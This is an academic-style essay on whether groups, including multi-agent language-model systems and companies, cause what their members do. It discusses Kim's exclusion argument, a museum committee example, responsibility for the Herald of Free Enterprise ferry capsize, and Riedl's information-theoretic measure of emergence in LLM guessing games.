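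A member's influence can also continue after the member is gone. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents that assessed job applicants and read one another's comments between rounds. The researchers instructed one agent to score applicants according to gender and ethnic stereotypes. The others picked up the bias and kept it after the researchers removed that agent. The shared comments from earlier rounds may have preserved the bias, much as minutes preserve a board's decision. The result shows only that the bias could continue without the agent that introduced it, since the other three remained. Replacing them too might have ended it.

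### When every member is a copy

Replacing one agent with another copy that has the same memory changes nothing that could affect the outcome. A group of copies therefore passes this replacement test trivially, because the realizers are not really different. Shapiro made the same point about firing patterns with the same average. Giving the new copy an empty memory makes the test harder, but the copy still responds to what it learns as the agent it replaced would.

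Using copies of one model also makes it difficult to tell how that model would behave in a mixed group. Huynh and colleagues point out that six copies that weigh the risk can play the same way as six copies that always pay the fair share. Four of their five models behaved like the second kind, paying roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero, even when the group would have done better on average by paying nothing.

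The bigger change is in which alternatives count as close. Each director on a human board decides independently, so the nearest alternatives seem to differ by one vote. One agent among 24 copies can also differ from the others, because it has its own memory and its choices are partly random. But an engineer can change all 24 at once by entering another model's name in a settings file. This is the largest possible change in terms of the number of agents affected, yet it may require as small a departure from actual events as one agent choosing a different letter. List and Menzies don't specify which measure to use in their account of similarity.

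Suppose a population of Llama agents has settled on "his", and the next two agents to meet both say "his". Whether the exact member profile made a difference depends on the alternatives:

- If the closest alternatives are ones in which a single agent remembers one encounter differently, the convention survives and the two agents almost certainly still say "his". The convention makes a difference and the exact profile does not.
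- If the only close alternative is a population of Qwen agents that has settled on "her", the convention disappears along with the profile. Both then make a difference, as the disc's being red and its being crimson did when the only other disc was blue.
- If both kinds of alternative are equally close, the two agents still say "his" in some of the situations where the profile is different, so the exact profile again makes no difference.

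The convention is still a cause in all three cases, provided that the agents would say something else without it. The second case resembles that of the three directors who always follow the chair, except that somebody could still persuade a human director to think for herself.

Shared training may link the agents even more closely. Critics of the naming experiment objected that the models' training data might have included similar games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to see how such populations behave in a well-established experimental setting, not whether conventions arise under arbitrary conditions. If the agents did remember a strategy from training, that would be another way in which no copy could easily have differed from the rest.

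Mixing models may make a group's members only slightly more independent than they would be if they all ran on the same model. Ganesh and colleagues also tried mixed groups and found that models from different families often share blind spots. Four reviewers running on four different models can therefore still overlook the same security flaw in a piece of code, and replacing one of them with a fifth model may not help.

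## Decisions that direct the members who made them

A group's members affect what it does, but its decisions also seem to affect what its members do, including those who voted against the decisions. Suppose a museum's five-member committee votes four to one to close the museum on Mondays. Ruth, the head of security and a committee member, is home ill and casts the one vote against by email. The secretary records the resolution in the minutes and sends them to all the staff. Ruth reads them, still thinks the decision is a mistake, and keeps the doors locked the following Monday.

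If the committee's decision caused her to do this, it was a case of downward causation, in which a higher-level property brings about a lower-level one. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, argued that higher-level causation requires downward causation. A cause can bring about a higher-level property only by bringing about the lower-level conditions on which that property depends, as a sculptor makes marble beautiful by changing its shape. Suppose the museum's decision leads the company that runs its café to close on Mondays too. The decision can do this only by changing what people at the company think or do. So if group decisions cannot affect individuals, they cannot affect other groups either.

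### A whole and its own parts

Kim saw nothing wrong with downward causation as such. A one-kilogram vase that falls from a window scatters the air molecules in its path, although no part of the vase weighs a kilogram. Those molecules are not parts of the vase, however, and Kim was more worried about wholes that act on their own parts. In an example from the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry, an eddy carries water molecules around, even though the eddy is nothing but those molecules moving in a circle.

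In one version of this idea, a whole has a property at a certain moment because one of its parts has another property at that moment, and the whole's property also causes the part to have its property. Kim rejected this version because he held that a thing can use the powers a property gives it only if it already has that property. While the part is still acquiring its property, the whole lacks the property that depends on it, and so cannot use that property's powers to affect the part. Similarly, the committee had decided nothing until enough members had voted yes, so its decision cannot have caused those votes.

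In the other version, a property of the whole at one time causes a part to change later. Kim found this no more mysterious than falling off a ladder and breaking an arm. Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, also sees no problem with influence over time. What Ruth did on Monday was not part of what made up the decision on Wednesday, so the causation is not circular.

The circularity can return if we are careless about dates. By summer, the museum's policy of closing on Mondays may consist largely of staff habits, including Ruth's habit of keeping the doors locked. If so, the policy as it stands on a Monday in July cannot cause her to keep them locked that morning, though the original decision still can.

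Kim thought that influence over time still faces the exclusion problem. The member profile on Wednesday, together with the committee's rules, guaranteed the decision, so if the decision was sufficient for the locked doors, the profile was too. The votes made up the decision rather than causing it, so the profile, the decision and the locked doors do not form a causal chain. Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, adds that counting both the profile and the decision as causes would turn every case of downward causation into overdetermination.

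He also claims that the same conclusion follows if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. He gives no separate argument for this, and it is false in the museum case if one more member might easily have voted no. With that extra no, the vote would have been three to two, the secretary would have recorded the same resolution, and Ruth would still have kept the doors locked. So her act depended on the decision but not on the exact votes.

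A group's decision can affect a member through her own beliefs and motives, although people who doubt that groups affect their members often treat these as a competing cause. Ruth believed that the committee had decided to close on Mondays, and she wanted to keep her job, which in the circumstances was enough for her to act as she did. But she formed the belief after the decision and because of it. Similarly, a weather forecast gets people to carry umbrellas only by giving them beliefs about rain, yet it still affects what they do. Kim's argument concerns a state and its own base at the same moment, so it gives no reason to think that a later link in a causal chain excludes an earlier one.

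### From the committee to Ruth

In *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, Lewis-Martin (2022) attributes to the philosopher Raimo Tuomela the view that group agents are real insofar as they influence action from the top down. Lewis-Martin agrees that a corporation sets the agenda whatever its employees think, and cites strikes as evidence, since a majority of members would never strike if their aims always matched the group's. An individualist can reply that a strike is a conflict between employees and managers, who are individuals too. The board's purchase of a safety device that none of its members wanted is harder to explain this way, because no side got what it wanted.

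Tuomela's claims are sometimes more cautious. In *Who Is Afraid of Group Agents and Group Minds?* (2013), he holds that the individual members are the only actors in the causal order, and that the group "does not literally cause anything qua an intentional agent". The group guides its members through what they have accepted together, which gives each a reason to act as a member. A person who thinks in what Tuomela calls the we-mode sets private interests aside and asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" If Ruth thinks this way, the committee's decision can be her reason for keeping the doors locked even though she voted against it.

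Lasagni (2022) describes Tuomela as wavering between realism and reductionism about group agents. The two views are compatible if top-down influence means only that what the members accept together shapes what each of them later does. But an individualist would have little reason to object to this. The effect also doesn't require the we-mode, since Ruth would have kept the doors locked even if she had cared only about her salary.

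Sawyer defended a bolder claim, supervenient causation, in the second part of *Nonreductive Individualism*. It is bolder because this causation need not work through people's awareness. The circularity objection does not apply to it, since a social property acts only on what individuals do later, but the exclusion problem still applies. Sawyer counted anything from physical violence to moral persuasion as social constraint, though Cresswell complains that he never explained how things like the state or the law exercise it.

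The decision affected Ruth through her awareness of it, since she would have opened the doors if she had never heard about the vote. But Sawyer is right about some cases. Suppose a technician reads the minutes and reprograms the electronic locks. On Monday Ruth, who hasn't read them, finds that her key card doesn't work and assumes it is broken. The decision has kept her from opening the doors even though she doesn't know about it. It still worked through the technician's awareness, so the example doesn't show that a decision can work without anyone's awareness.

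Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, argue that causes operate only within a level. On their account, one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of the mechanism for something the other does. Size does not determine level, so a virus can kill a general through ordinary causation. When a whole seems to act on its own parts, ordinary causation is combined with constitution, the relation between a whole and what makes it up. For example, when a man starts to play tennis, his muscle cells use more glucose. His playing consists partly in nerve signals reaching his muscles. Those signals make the muscles contract and use up stored energy. The resulting chemical changes speed up the breakdown of glucose, and his playing is not an additional cause.

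Similarly, the committee's decision consisted in its members voting under its rules. The votes led the secretary to write the minutes, and Ruth formed her belief by reading them. In *Downward Causation*, Hodgson defends a version of the idea but likewise rules out social forces that override the principles of individual psychology.

Craver and Bechtel assume that there are higher-level causes, so on their account the decision can still have had effects. But if a guard from outside the committee had kept the doors locked, the decision could have caused this in the same way that the virus killed the general. Because Ruth sits on the committee, the same email with the same result oddly seems to need a different analysis. They could answer that Ruth and the guard are both parts of the larger mechanism by which the museum opens and closes. In *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and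 Dynamics*, Bechtel (2016) conceded that the earlier paper did not specify well enough when things make up a higher-level mechanism, and proposed identifying mechanisms with modules in a network.

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward proposes to avoid the problem by holding that only variables can be causes, such as a voltage or a committee's choice of closing day. He agrees that wholes do not cause their parts, because both are things rather than variables and because in some cases, such as a body of water and its molecules, the two are not distinct enough to be cause and effect. But on his view a variable of a whole can affect a variable of one of its parts, provided that each can be set to any of its values whatever the value of the other.

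His main example is the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, which affects the channels that are part of that membrane. The currents through the channels also affect the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a level they chose, whatever the channels did, and then measured how the channels responded.

The committee's decision and Ruth's act pass Woodward's test because the committee can decide to close while Ruth opens the doors anyway, and she can keep them locked when the committee has decided nothing. The decision and the full set of votes fail this test, because a committee that decides by majority cannot approve a proposal that all its members vote against. So the votes constitute the decision, and the decision can cause what a member does afterward, whether or not that member voted.

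Woodward also requires that all or nearly all the ways of realizing a cause have the same effect. This is stricter than List and Menzies's realization-insensitivity, which requires only that some of the other realizers have that effect. Suppose Ruth respects a four-to-one vote but would defy a vote of three to two. Then the committee's decision to close has no uniform effect on her, and the fact that at least four members voted for it is a better candidate for the cause.

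### The decision or the belief?

Daniel Little, in *Downward causation* (2018), holds that individuals' thoughts and actions generate all social phenomena, but that institutions still have real effects on individuals. A critic may suspect that in Ruth's case her belief about the decision did all the work. Let D be the committee's decision to close on Mondays, B Ruth's belief that it has so decided, and A her keeping the doors locked on Monday. The decision and the belief each have to satisfy a pair of conditionals:

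- for the decision, D □→ A and ¬D □→ ¬A
- for the belief, B □→ A and ¬B □→ ¬A

If the secretary reliably sends out accurate minutes and Ruth reliably reads and follows them, all four conditionals are true, so the decision and the belief are both causes. List and Menzies's exclusion theorem doesn't apply to this pair, because Ruth's belief doesn't realize the decision.

Mistakes can separate the two.

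| What happened | Committee's decision | Ruth's belief about it | Doors on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate minutes | Close on Mondays | Close on Mondays | Locked |
| Lost email | Close on Mondays | No change | Open |
| Wrong result in the minutes | No change | Close on Mondays | Locked |
| Wrong day in the minutes | Close on Tuesdays | Close on Mondays | Locked |

Ruth's actions follow her belief in every row, so the belief is the more reliable cause. But the lost email and the wrong result show only that the decision cannot guide Ruth when its connection to her belief has failed. Similarly, a doorbell with a cut wire doesn't show that pressing the button never rings the bell.

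The case of the mistyped day is less simple. If the committee had decided nothing, the secretary would have had no resolution to mistype, and Ruth would have opened the doors on Monday, so the negative conditional is true of the decision to close on Tuesdays. Whether the positive conditional is true again depends on the innermost sphere. If the sphere includes situations in which the secretary types the right day, the decision did not cause Ruth to keep the doors locked on Monday. If it contains only the actual situation, the decision did cause this, but did not direct her to do it. A decision directs someone only if what she does depends on what the group decided, so that a different choice of day would have led her to lock up on that day instead.

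Ruth's belief also doesn't explain why everyone's actions fit together. On the first Monday, the cleaners stayed at home and the ticket office sold no tickets. Each person acted on their own belief, but the beliefs agreed because they all came from one decision. Forging an email to Ruth could change what she did, but persuading the committee to choose another day could change what everyone did.

The minutes are a stronger rival than the belief, since forged minutes sent to all the staff would also have changed what everyone did. A mistake in the minutes can help to distinguish their influence from the decision's. If the committee notices that "Mondays" should have been "Tuesdays", the secretary corrects the minutes and Ruth changes the day. Over a few weeks, her actions therefore follow the decision rather than the original minutes. In an organization whose rules make signed minutes final,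 nobody would make the correction, and it would be more accurate to identify the decision with the content of the signed minutes.

### Decisions and habits

Suppose that the committee never discussed Mondays. No trains run to the museum that day, so the staff stay at home and the museum is always shut. People may say that the museum closes on Mondays, much as they talk about what "the market" demands. Lewis-Martin treats such talk about the market as shorthand for a pattern in what individuals believe and do. Ruth's staying at home is part of the pattern at the museum, so the pattern cannot cause it. The pattern also fails Woodward's test, because nobody could keep the museum shut every Monday while having Ruth open it every Monday.

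Past behavior can still affect later behavior. A new guard who finds the museum shut three Mondays in a row may stop coming in on Mondays. The language models that settled on a name were likewise responding to their records of earlier choices. So influence over time does not distinguish a decision from a habit. But unlike a habit, which can influence people only through what somebody has already done, a decision can get them to do something for the first time. Ruth kept the doors locked on the first Monday after the vote, although the museum had never closed on a Monday before.

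A good test is to change the decision while leaving the trains and everyone's preferences as they were. Suppose the committee votes to close on Tuesdays instead, and Ruth would still rather not close at all. The decision directs her if she then opens the museum on Monday and keeps it locked on Tuesday, but not if she and the rest of the staff still stay at home on Mondays and come in on Tuesdays. Her disagreement makes the test more informative, because a member who wanted Tuesdays off might have stayed at home anyway.

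## The Herald of Free Enterprise: are individuals still responsible?

If the committee's decision caused Ruth to keep the museum's doors locked, is she still responsible for doing so? Philosophers usually discuss this question with a more serious case, the capsize of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on March 6, 1987. The capsize killed 193 people, according to the British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015).

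The ship sailed with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, and the ship capsized within about two minutes. Barry Sheen, the judge who led the official inquiry, found that the assistant bosun, a junior member of the deck crew whose job was to close the doors, had been asleep in his cabin. The chief officer had orders to make sure the doors were closed, but officers had come to take this to mean making sure that someone was on the way to close them. The chief officer thought he saw the assistant bosun coming and left for the bridge, where he also had to be before sailing. The bosun, who had also been on the car deck, told the inquiry that closing the doors had never been part of his job.

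The captain, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge. The company's standing orders told captains to assume that a ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did. Some captains had asked for warning lights to show whether the doors were closed, since another of the company's ferries had sailed with its doors open in 1983 after its assistant bosun fell asleep. Managers ashore treated the request as a joke. The company fitted the lights within days of the disaster.

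Sheen suspended the captain's license for a year and the chief officer's for two, but he found that the underlying faults lay higher up in the company, writing that "from top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness."

### Looking for one guilty person

Prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. The company's lawyers argued in *P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd* that only a natural person could commit the crime. The judge, Michael Turner, rejected this argument, but the company could still be guilty only through the guilt of someone senior enough to count as its controlling mind.

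The trial collapsed in October 1990 after 27 days, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. The prosecution had to show an "obvious" risk that the ferry would sail with its doors open and capsize. Turner said, "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them." He found too little evidence against the company and five of the individuals, including Lewry. The prosecutors then dropped the charges against the chief officer and the assistant bosun. Convicting the assistant bosun would not have helped to convict the company, because he was too junior to be its controlling mind.

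The Court of Appeal confirmed the rule ten years later in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000). A high-speed train with two safety systems switched off had hit a freight train at Southall, in west London, killing seven passengers. The train company pleaded guilty to a safety offense and paid a fine of £1.5 million, but the court held that it could not be guilty of manslaughter unless an identified individual was. The court also refused to combine several people's minor failings into one gross failing by the company. In the terms of the exclusion argument, English judges looked for guilt in one senior member at a time, and ignored both the company's own attitudes and the member profile as a whole.

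This made large companies hard to convict. In a firm run by its owner, the person who neglects safety is also the controlling mind, whereas a ferry company's directors may never go onto the car deck. In 1996 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a new offense of "corporate killing". Bennetto reported in the *Independent* that the commission gave the Herald disaster as one of its examples.

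Parliament created a similar offense in 2007. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter*, an organization commits it if the way people manage or organize its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care to the person who died. Senior management must account for a substantial part of the breach. Under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, a breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what one can reasonably expect of the organization. The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* state that the organization's guilt no longer depends on the guilt of any individual. A prosecutor could now build a case against a ferry company on its standing orders and its refusal to fit warning lights, without first proving that a manager was guilty of manslaughter.

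### Can the company be responsible?

Pettit used the ferry case in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) to argue that companies can be responsible in their own right. He thought that if only individuals can be responsible, there will sometimes be a "deficit in the accounting books", where less blame can be assigned than the harm seems to warrant.

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, agrees with the conclusion but points out that the deficit alone does not support it. Suppose an unforeseeable mix of pedestrians in a town center leads to a stampede, although nobody has done anything wrong. Nobody is responsible, and the need for someone to blame doesn't turn the crowd into a culprit. The ferry disaster might be similar, so List asks what any agent must be like to be responsible for what it does. He gives three conditions:

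1. The agent can make judgments about right and wrong and act on them.
2. It has the information it needs to make those judgments, or reasonable access to it.
3. It has freedom and control over its choices.

The ferry company probably met the second condition, since its managers had the captains' requests on file and some knew of earlier sailings with open doors. It could also have bought the lights. Whether it could make moral judgments depends on whether it had a working procedure for raising and settling questions of safety. List proposes that governments license companies for dangerous work only if they have such procedures. He says that if the ferry company did not meet the conditions, nobody should have allowed it to run ferries. Licensing would protect later passengers, but it would not remove the responsibility deficit for the 1987 disaster.

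Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, thinks it is a mistake to excuse a company because its own procedures prevent it from doing the right thing. He imagines a firm whose constitution forbids it to consider the environment if doing so would reduce profits. When it poisons a village's water, the villagers are unlikely to accept the excuse that it was unable to consider the harm. On Piovarchy's account, the firm is blameworthy because its conduct reflects an objectionable judgment about what counts as a reason, even if it could not have judged otherwise. The same would apply to a ferry company that threw away every safety complaint unread. Piovarchy considers the reply that the villagers should blame the people who wrote the constitution, but finds it less attractive than his own account. The actual ferry company's managers read the complaints and dismissed them,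 so the excuse does not apply to it.

### Does blaming the company clear its members?

List bases a company's control on difference-making, which seems to threaten the responsibility of individuals. Szigeti develops this worry. The company's policy here is its standing judgment that captains may assume their ships are ready for sea.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had causal control over it.
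2. The company's policy was a difference-making cause of the disaster.
3. The disaster would still have happened if a slightly different member profile had realized the same policy.
4. So, by downwards exclusion, the members' states did not cause the disaster.
5. So no member was responsible for it.

Szigeti concludes that responsibility would move from the members to the company. Pettit and List wanted the company to be responsible in addition to its members, so they would have closed one gap in responsibility but created a new one among the members.

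The second premise is doubtful. Lewry's lawyer said after the trial that the procedures had proved safe on 60,000 crossings. If the assistant bosun might easily have woken up, the same policy could easily have led to an ordinary trip to Dover, so it did not guarantee the capsize even in very similar circumstances. The policy is a better candidate for the cause of the ship leaving port without anyone on the bridge knowing whether the doors were closed. This presumably happened on most crossings, whoever was on duty.

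Even if the policy caused the unchecked departure, the fourth step does not follow. List and Menzies's theorem excludes the policy's exact realizer, which is at most the complete member profile, down to how firmly each manager believed that the lights were a waste of money. If one manager had been a little less sure, the profile would have been different but the ship would still have left unchecked, so the exact profile made no difference. But if Lewry had sent somebody to look at the doors, he would have learned that they were open. His failure to ask, which was part of that profile, therefore did make a difference.

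Lewry's failure to ask is a cause however easily he might have asked. If situations in which he asks belong to the innermost sphere, the company's policy no longer guarantees an unchecked departure and stops being a cause, but his failure to ask remains one. If those situations are further away, both are causes.

The theorem is even less relevant to the assistant bosun, because his being asleep that evening did not help realize the company's policy, just as Ruth's belief did not help realize the museum's decision. The table compares the people involved, assuming the rest of the crew would still have behaved as they did.

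| Role | What he did | Would acting otherwise have prevented the capsize? | Did this help to make up the company's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant bosun | Slept through the call to his post | Yes | No |
| Chief officer | Left before the doors were closed | Yes | Only as part of a habit among officers |
| Captain | Sailed without asking about the doors | Yes | Only as part of a habit among captains |
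| A manager ashore | Turned down the warning lights | Not if his colleagues would still have refused | Yes |

The manager is the hardest to blame on a difference-making account. But he might escape blame because he had like-minded colleagues, and they would have the same effect even if the company had no attitudes.

### When one manager decides

Sometimes a company's judgment depends on one person. Suppose a single director settled whether the ferries would have warning lights. If he had wanted them, the company would have judged them necessary and bought them. His opinion and the company's judgment then both made a difference to their absence. (The exact member profile still did not, since a slight change in a deckhand's opinions would have produced no lights.)

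Szigeti thinks this result is no better for Pettit and List, because if the same conditionals are true of the company and the director, the company has no causal role or responsibility beyond the director's. Szigeti can cite List and Spiekermann, who say that realization-sensitive causal relations are fully reducible to the lower level.

The inference is too quick, because the director's opinion and the company's judgment could make the same difference to whether the lights were bought and yet be distinct. The company's judgment could outlast his resignation. But Szigeti is right that blaming the company adds little here. The director knew what he was refusing and could have decided otherwise, so he can be blamed for the refusal. The deficit that worries Pettit is more likely to arise when many people share a decision.

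### Refusals that made no difference

Suppose instead that four managers considered the request for lights, that two votes were enough to approve it, and that all four refused. As on a board where nobody is pivotal, no single refusal made a difference, because one vote in favor would not have been enough. It would still be absurd to conclude that none of the managers had anything to do with the result.

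List therefore suggests a weaker test, which legal theorists call NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A person's act contributes to an outcome if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been without the act. Any three of the four refusals were enough to block the lights, but two would not have been. So each manager's refusal is a necessary element of a sufficient set, even though the lights would have been blocked without it.

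The test also covers the crew. The assistant bosun's absence, the chief officer's departure for the bridge and the captain's failure to ask were all necessary parts of the set of conditions that sank the ship. So was the work of the harbor staff who cast off the ropes, but nobody blames them. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees therefore treat passing the NESS test as only one condition of responsibility. The person must also be a moral agent and have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. The managers had such an opportunity when they read the captains' requests. The assistant bosun had none while he was asleep, so any blame he deserves must be for something earlier, such as lying down without making sure someone would wake him.

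Even the NESS test doesn't guarantee that individuals will bear enough blame for the outcome. Braham and van Hees argued in *Responsibility Voids* (2011) that committees can reach decisions for which no member is responsible, and not only for causal reasons. The members may not have known enough, or may have had no reasonable alternative. The ferry's chief officer could plead that he had orders to be in two places at once. If everyone in a company has a partial excuse of this kind, their combined blame can still be too little for 193 deaths, even if each of them was a cause.

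Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they knowingly take part in it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. In a memo, the company's operations manager at Zeebrugge had told staff to pressure officers who loaded too slowly, and said he wanted ships to leave 15 minutes early. The *Herald* might have left just as hurriedly without the memo, but he still took part in a common effort to save time by taking less care. However, he did not take part in an effort to sail with the doors open, and it is unclear how far his complicity in the haste makes him accountable for drownings he didn't foresee. Kutz's account works better for people who carry out a policy whose harm they can see.

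### Can anyone blame a program?

List and Pettit's older answer is that the company's routine programmed for a departure with open doors, and the crew implemented it. If this crew had not let that happen, another would have sooner or later.

The safe crossings are compatible with this. Suppose each crossing had only a 1 in 60,000 chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in 60,000 crossings would then be 1 − (1 − 1/60,000)^60,000, or about 63%. On these figures, the routine programmed for a ship to sink at some point, because it made that likely, but it did not program for the *Herald* to sink on March 6, which was still very unlikely.

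Szigeti objects that programming of either sort gives no reason to blame the company. Since programming does not itself produce the effect, he compares it to a statistical profile. Suppose people with a certain background are very likely to commit burglary, so that if one of them doesn't rob a given house, another will. The profile programs for the burglary, but holding it responsible would be a category mistake. One could answer that a company, unlike a profile, writes its own program. Szigeti replies that people wrote it, so the same question arises about their acts, and that it doesn't matter who wrote the program if it has no effect on those who carry it out. The chief officer was free to stay on the car deck until the doors were closed, and on Szigeti's view the routine was only a basis for predicting that he would not.

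This objection to the program model is convincing, because nobody can blame a statistic such as a 63% chance of disaster. But the company's standing orders made a difference to what the crew did, rather than just making it predictable. If the company had required the chief officer to report that the doors were closed, he would have had to check, and Lewry would have known whether they were. Szigeti accepts difference-making as a kind of causal control.

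He thinks the other half of the dilemma is that the company can have causal control only by taking it from its members or by sharing a role that is really theirs. Neither is true of the *Herald*. Lewry's failure to ask was a cause whether or not the company's policy was also one. The policy's causal role also doesn't reduce to his, since new standing orders would have protected the whole fleet, while a question from Lewry would have protected one ship on one evening.

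An individualist can still say that new standing orders would have had to come from some managers. List grants that the chief officer bears responsibility for enacting a company's decisions, the directors for authorizing them and the founders for designing its organization. But he denies that these shares must add up to the company's responsibility, because the members do not themselves perform the company's acts. He compares them to the cerebellum, which contributes to a person's acts without performing them. Even if someone replaced it with a device that was an agent in its own right, the acts would still be the person's. The comparison supports List's claim about whose act it was, but the device raises the question of individual responsibility again, since a device that foresaw the harm and helped anyway would surely share the blame.

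### Responsibility gaps and machines

List extended his account to artificial intelligence in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Companies and autonomous AI systems are both nonhuman agents that pursue goals and can do serious harm, and the humans involved may not deserve blame in proportion to that harm. List tentatively holds that an AI system could itself be responsible if it met the same conditions as a company. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or somebody has accepted liability in advance. This resembles his proposal for licensing ferry companies.

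Suppose a program decides when a ferry's doors are closed and when the ship may leave, and it sends the ship out with the doors open. The exclusion worry does not apply to the engineers who wrote the program. Lewry and the managers were members of the company, and their states helped to realize its policies, but the engineers are not parts of the program. Their work was an earlier cause of its decision, and List and Menzies's theorem doesn't exclude earlier causes. If the engineers escape blame, it will be because they could not have foreseen what the program would do.

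Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that such cases leave a gap. In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), they argue that the harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think we should worry instead about machines with too little control to be acceptably safe. List can agree about many cases, since he too thinks that some harms are nobody's fault. He disagrees with them about whether the machine itself could ever be to blame. List notes that a court can fine a ferry company or ban it from operating, but a door program has no money of its own, and a ban on using it would penalize only its owner.

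## Ten language models guessing a number: measuring whether a group is more than its members

The tests so far depend on what would have happened if a group or its members had been different. Another approach is to record what the members do and calculate whether the group's state helps predict the future in a way that no single member's state does. Riedl (2025) did this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with groups of ten language models playing a guessing game.

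Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The only feedback after each round is whether the total was "too high" or "too low". The agents can't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know the size of the group. Robert Goldstone and colleagues developed the game for people and found that human groups can reliably win it when their members take on different roles.

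Suppose the target is 173. If every agent guesses the midpoint of the range, 25, the total is 250, which is too high. If they all try 12 next, the total is 120, which is too low. After a few rounds, they narrow the choice to 17, which is too low, and 18, which is too high. Ten agents who always guess alike can reach only multiples of ten, so they will alternate between 170 and 180 forever. They would reach 173 if seven stayed at 17 and three moved to 18, but they have no way to agree on which three.

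Riedl first ran 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents and found that each extra member lowered the odds of winning by about 8%. The main experiment used ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- In the plain condition, the agents got the rules, their own past guesses and advice to keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- In the persona condition, each agent also got a short biography, such as that of a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
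- In the theory-of-mind condition, the agents got biographies and instructions to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often the groups won. Riedl was mainly interested in how they played.

### Information that members carry jointly

Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose a lamp on a staircase has a switch at each end, and flipping either one turns the lamp on or off. If the switches are set independently and each is equally likely to be up or down, you learn nothing about whether the lamp is on from the position of one switch, but you learn the full one bit from the positions of both. Information that is available only from the two switches together is called synergy. If two thermometers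 in the same room always agree, their information about the temperature is redundant, since either would do.

Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

To study a group over time, researchers use time-delayed mutual information, which relates the state at one moment to the state at a later one. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, use it in a practical criterion for what they call causal emergence. Let V be a feature of the group and Xₖ the state of member k. The score is

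Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

The first term measures how well the group feature predicts its own next value. The sum adds up how well each member alone predicts that value. Rosas and colleagues prove that if Ψ is positive, the group feature predicts something about the future that no single member predicts.

In a simplified version of their main example, each member of a group holds a 0 or a 1. The digits change at random at each step, except that an even number of 1s stays even and an odd number stays odd. Whether the number is even at one step therefore perfectly predicts whether it is even at the next, while no single member's digit predicts anything, so Ψ is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

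A negative score is inconclusive, because the sum counts redundant information once for every member who carries it. If ten agents switch between high and low guesses together, each agent's guess predicts the next total as well as the present total does, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. Another group might have a good deal of synergy but also enough redundancy to make its score negative. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) offers versions of the score that correct for this.

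In the guessing game, Riedl defined Xₖ as the gap between an agent's guess and a tenth of the target, and V as the gap between the group's total and the target. Riedl classified each value only as high or low because the games were too short to support finer distinctions. Short games also distort estimates of information, so Riedl repeatedly shuffled the order of the rounds in small blocks, recalculated the score each time, and subtracted the median shuffled score from the real one.

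A second test checked pairs of agents for synergy by measuring how much their present guesses jointly revealed about their next ones. A third measured how well three agents together predicted the group's next error and compared this with how well the best two of them predicted it.

### What the groups of ten did

The table gives the main results for GPT-4.1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

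| Condition | Corrected Ψ above zero | Groups with significant synergy in pairs | Three agents predict the group's next error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | 37% | No (p = 0.97) |
| Persona | Yes (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | 44% | No (p = 0.85) |
| Theory of mind | Yes (p = 0.02) | 18% | Yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

The evidence from the practical criterion is weaker than the first column suggests. Only about 3.5% of the groups individually had a p-value below 0.05, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance, but a joint test of all the groups was highly significant. When Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, a similar share of groups (3.3%) fell below 0.05, but the joint test was not significant (p = 1). The joint result for GPT-4.1 therefore seems to come from many groups that each scored slightly higher than their shuffled versions.

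The effect is also small. With linear time trends removed, the median corrected score was about 0.07 bits. The largest was 4.88 bits, but Ψ cannot exceed 1 bit when the group's error can only be high or low, so the correction must have overshot badly in some groups. A few such groups would have little effect on the test in the table because it uses ranks.

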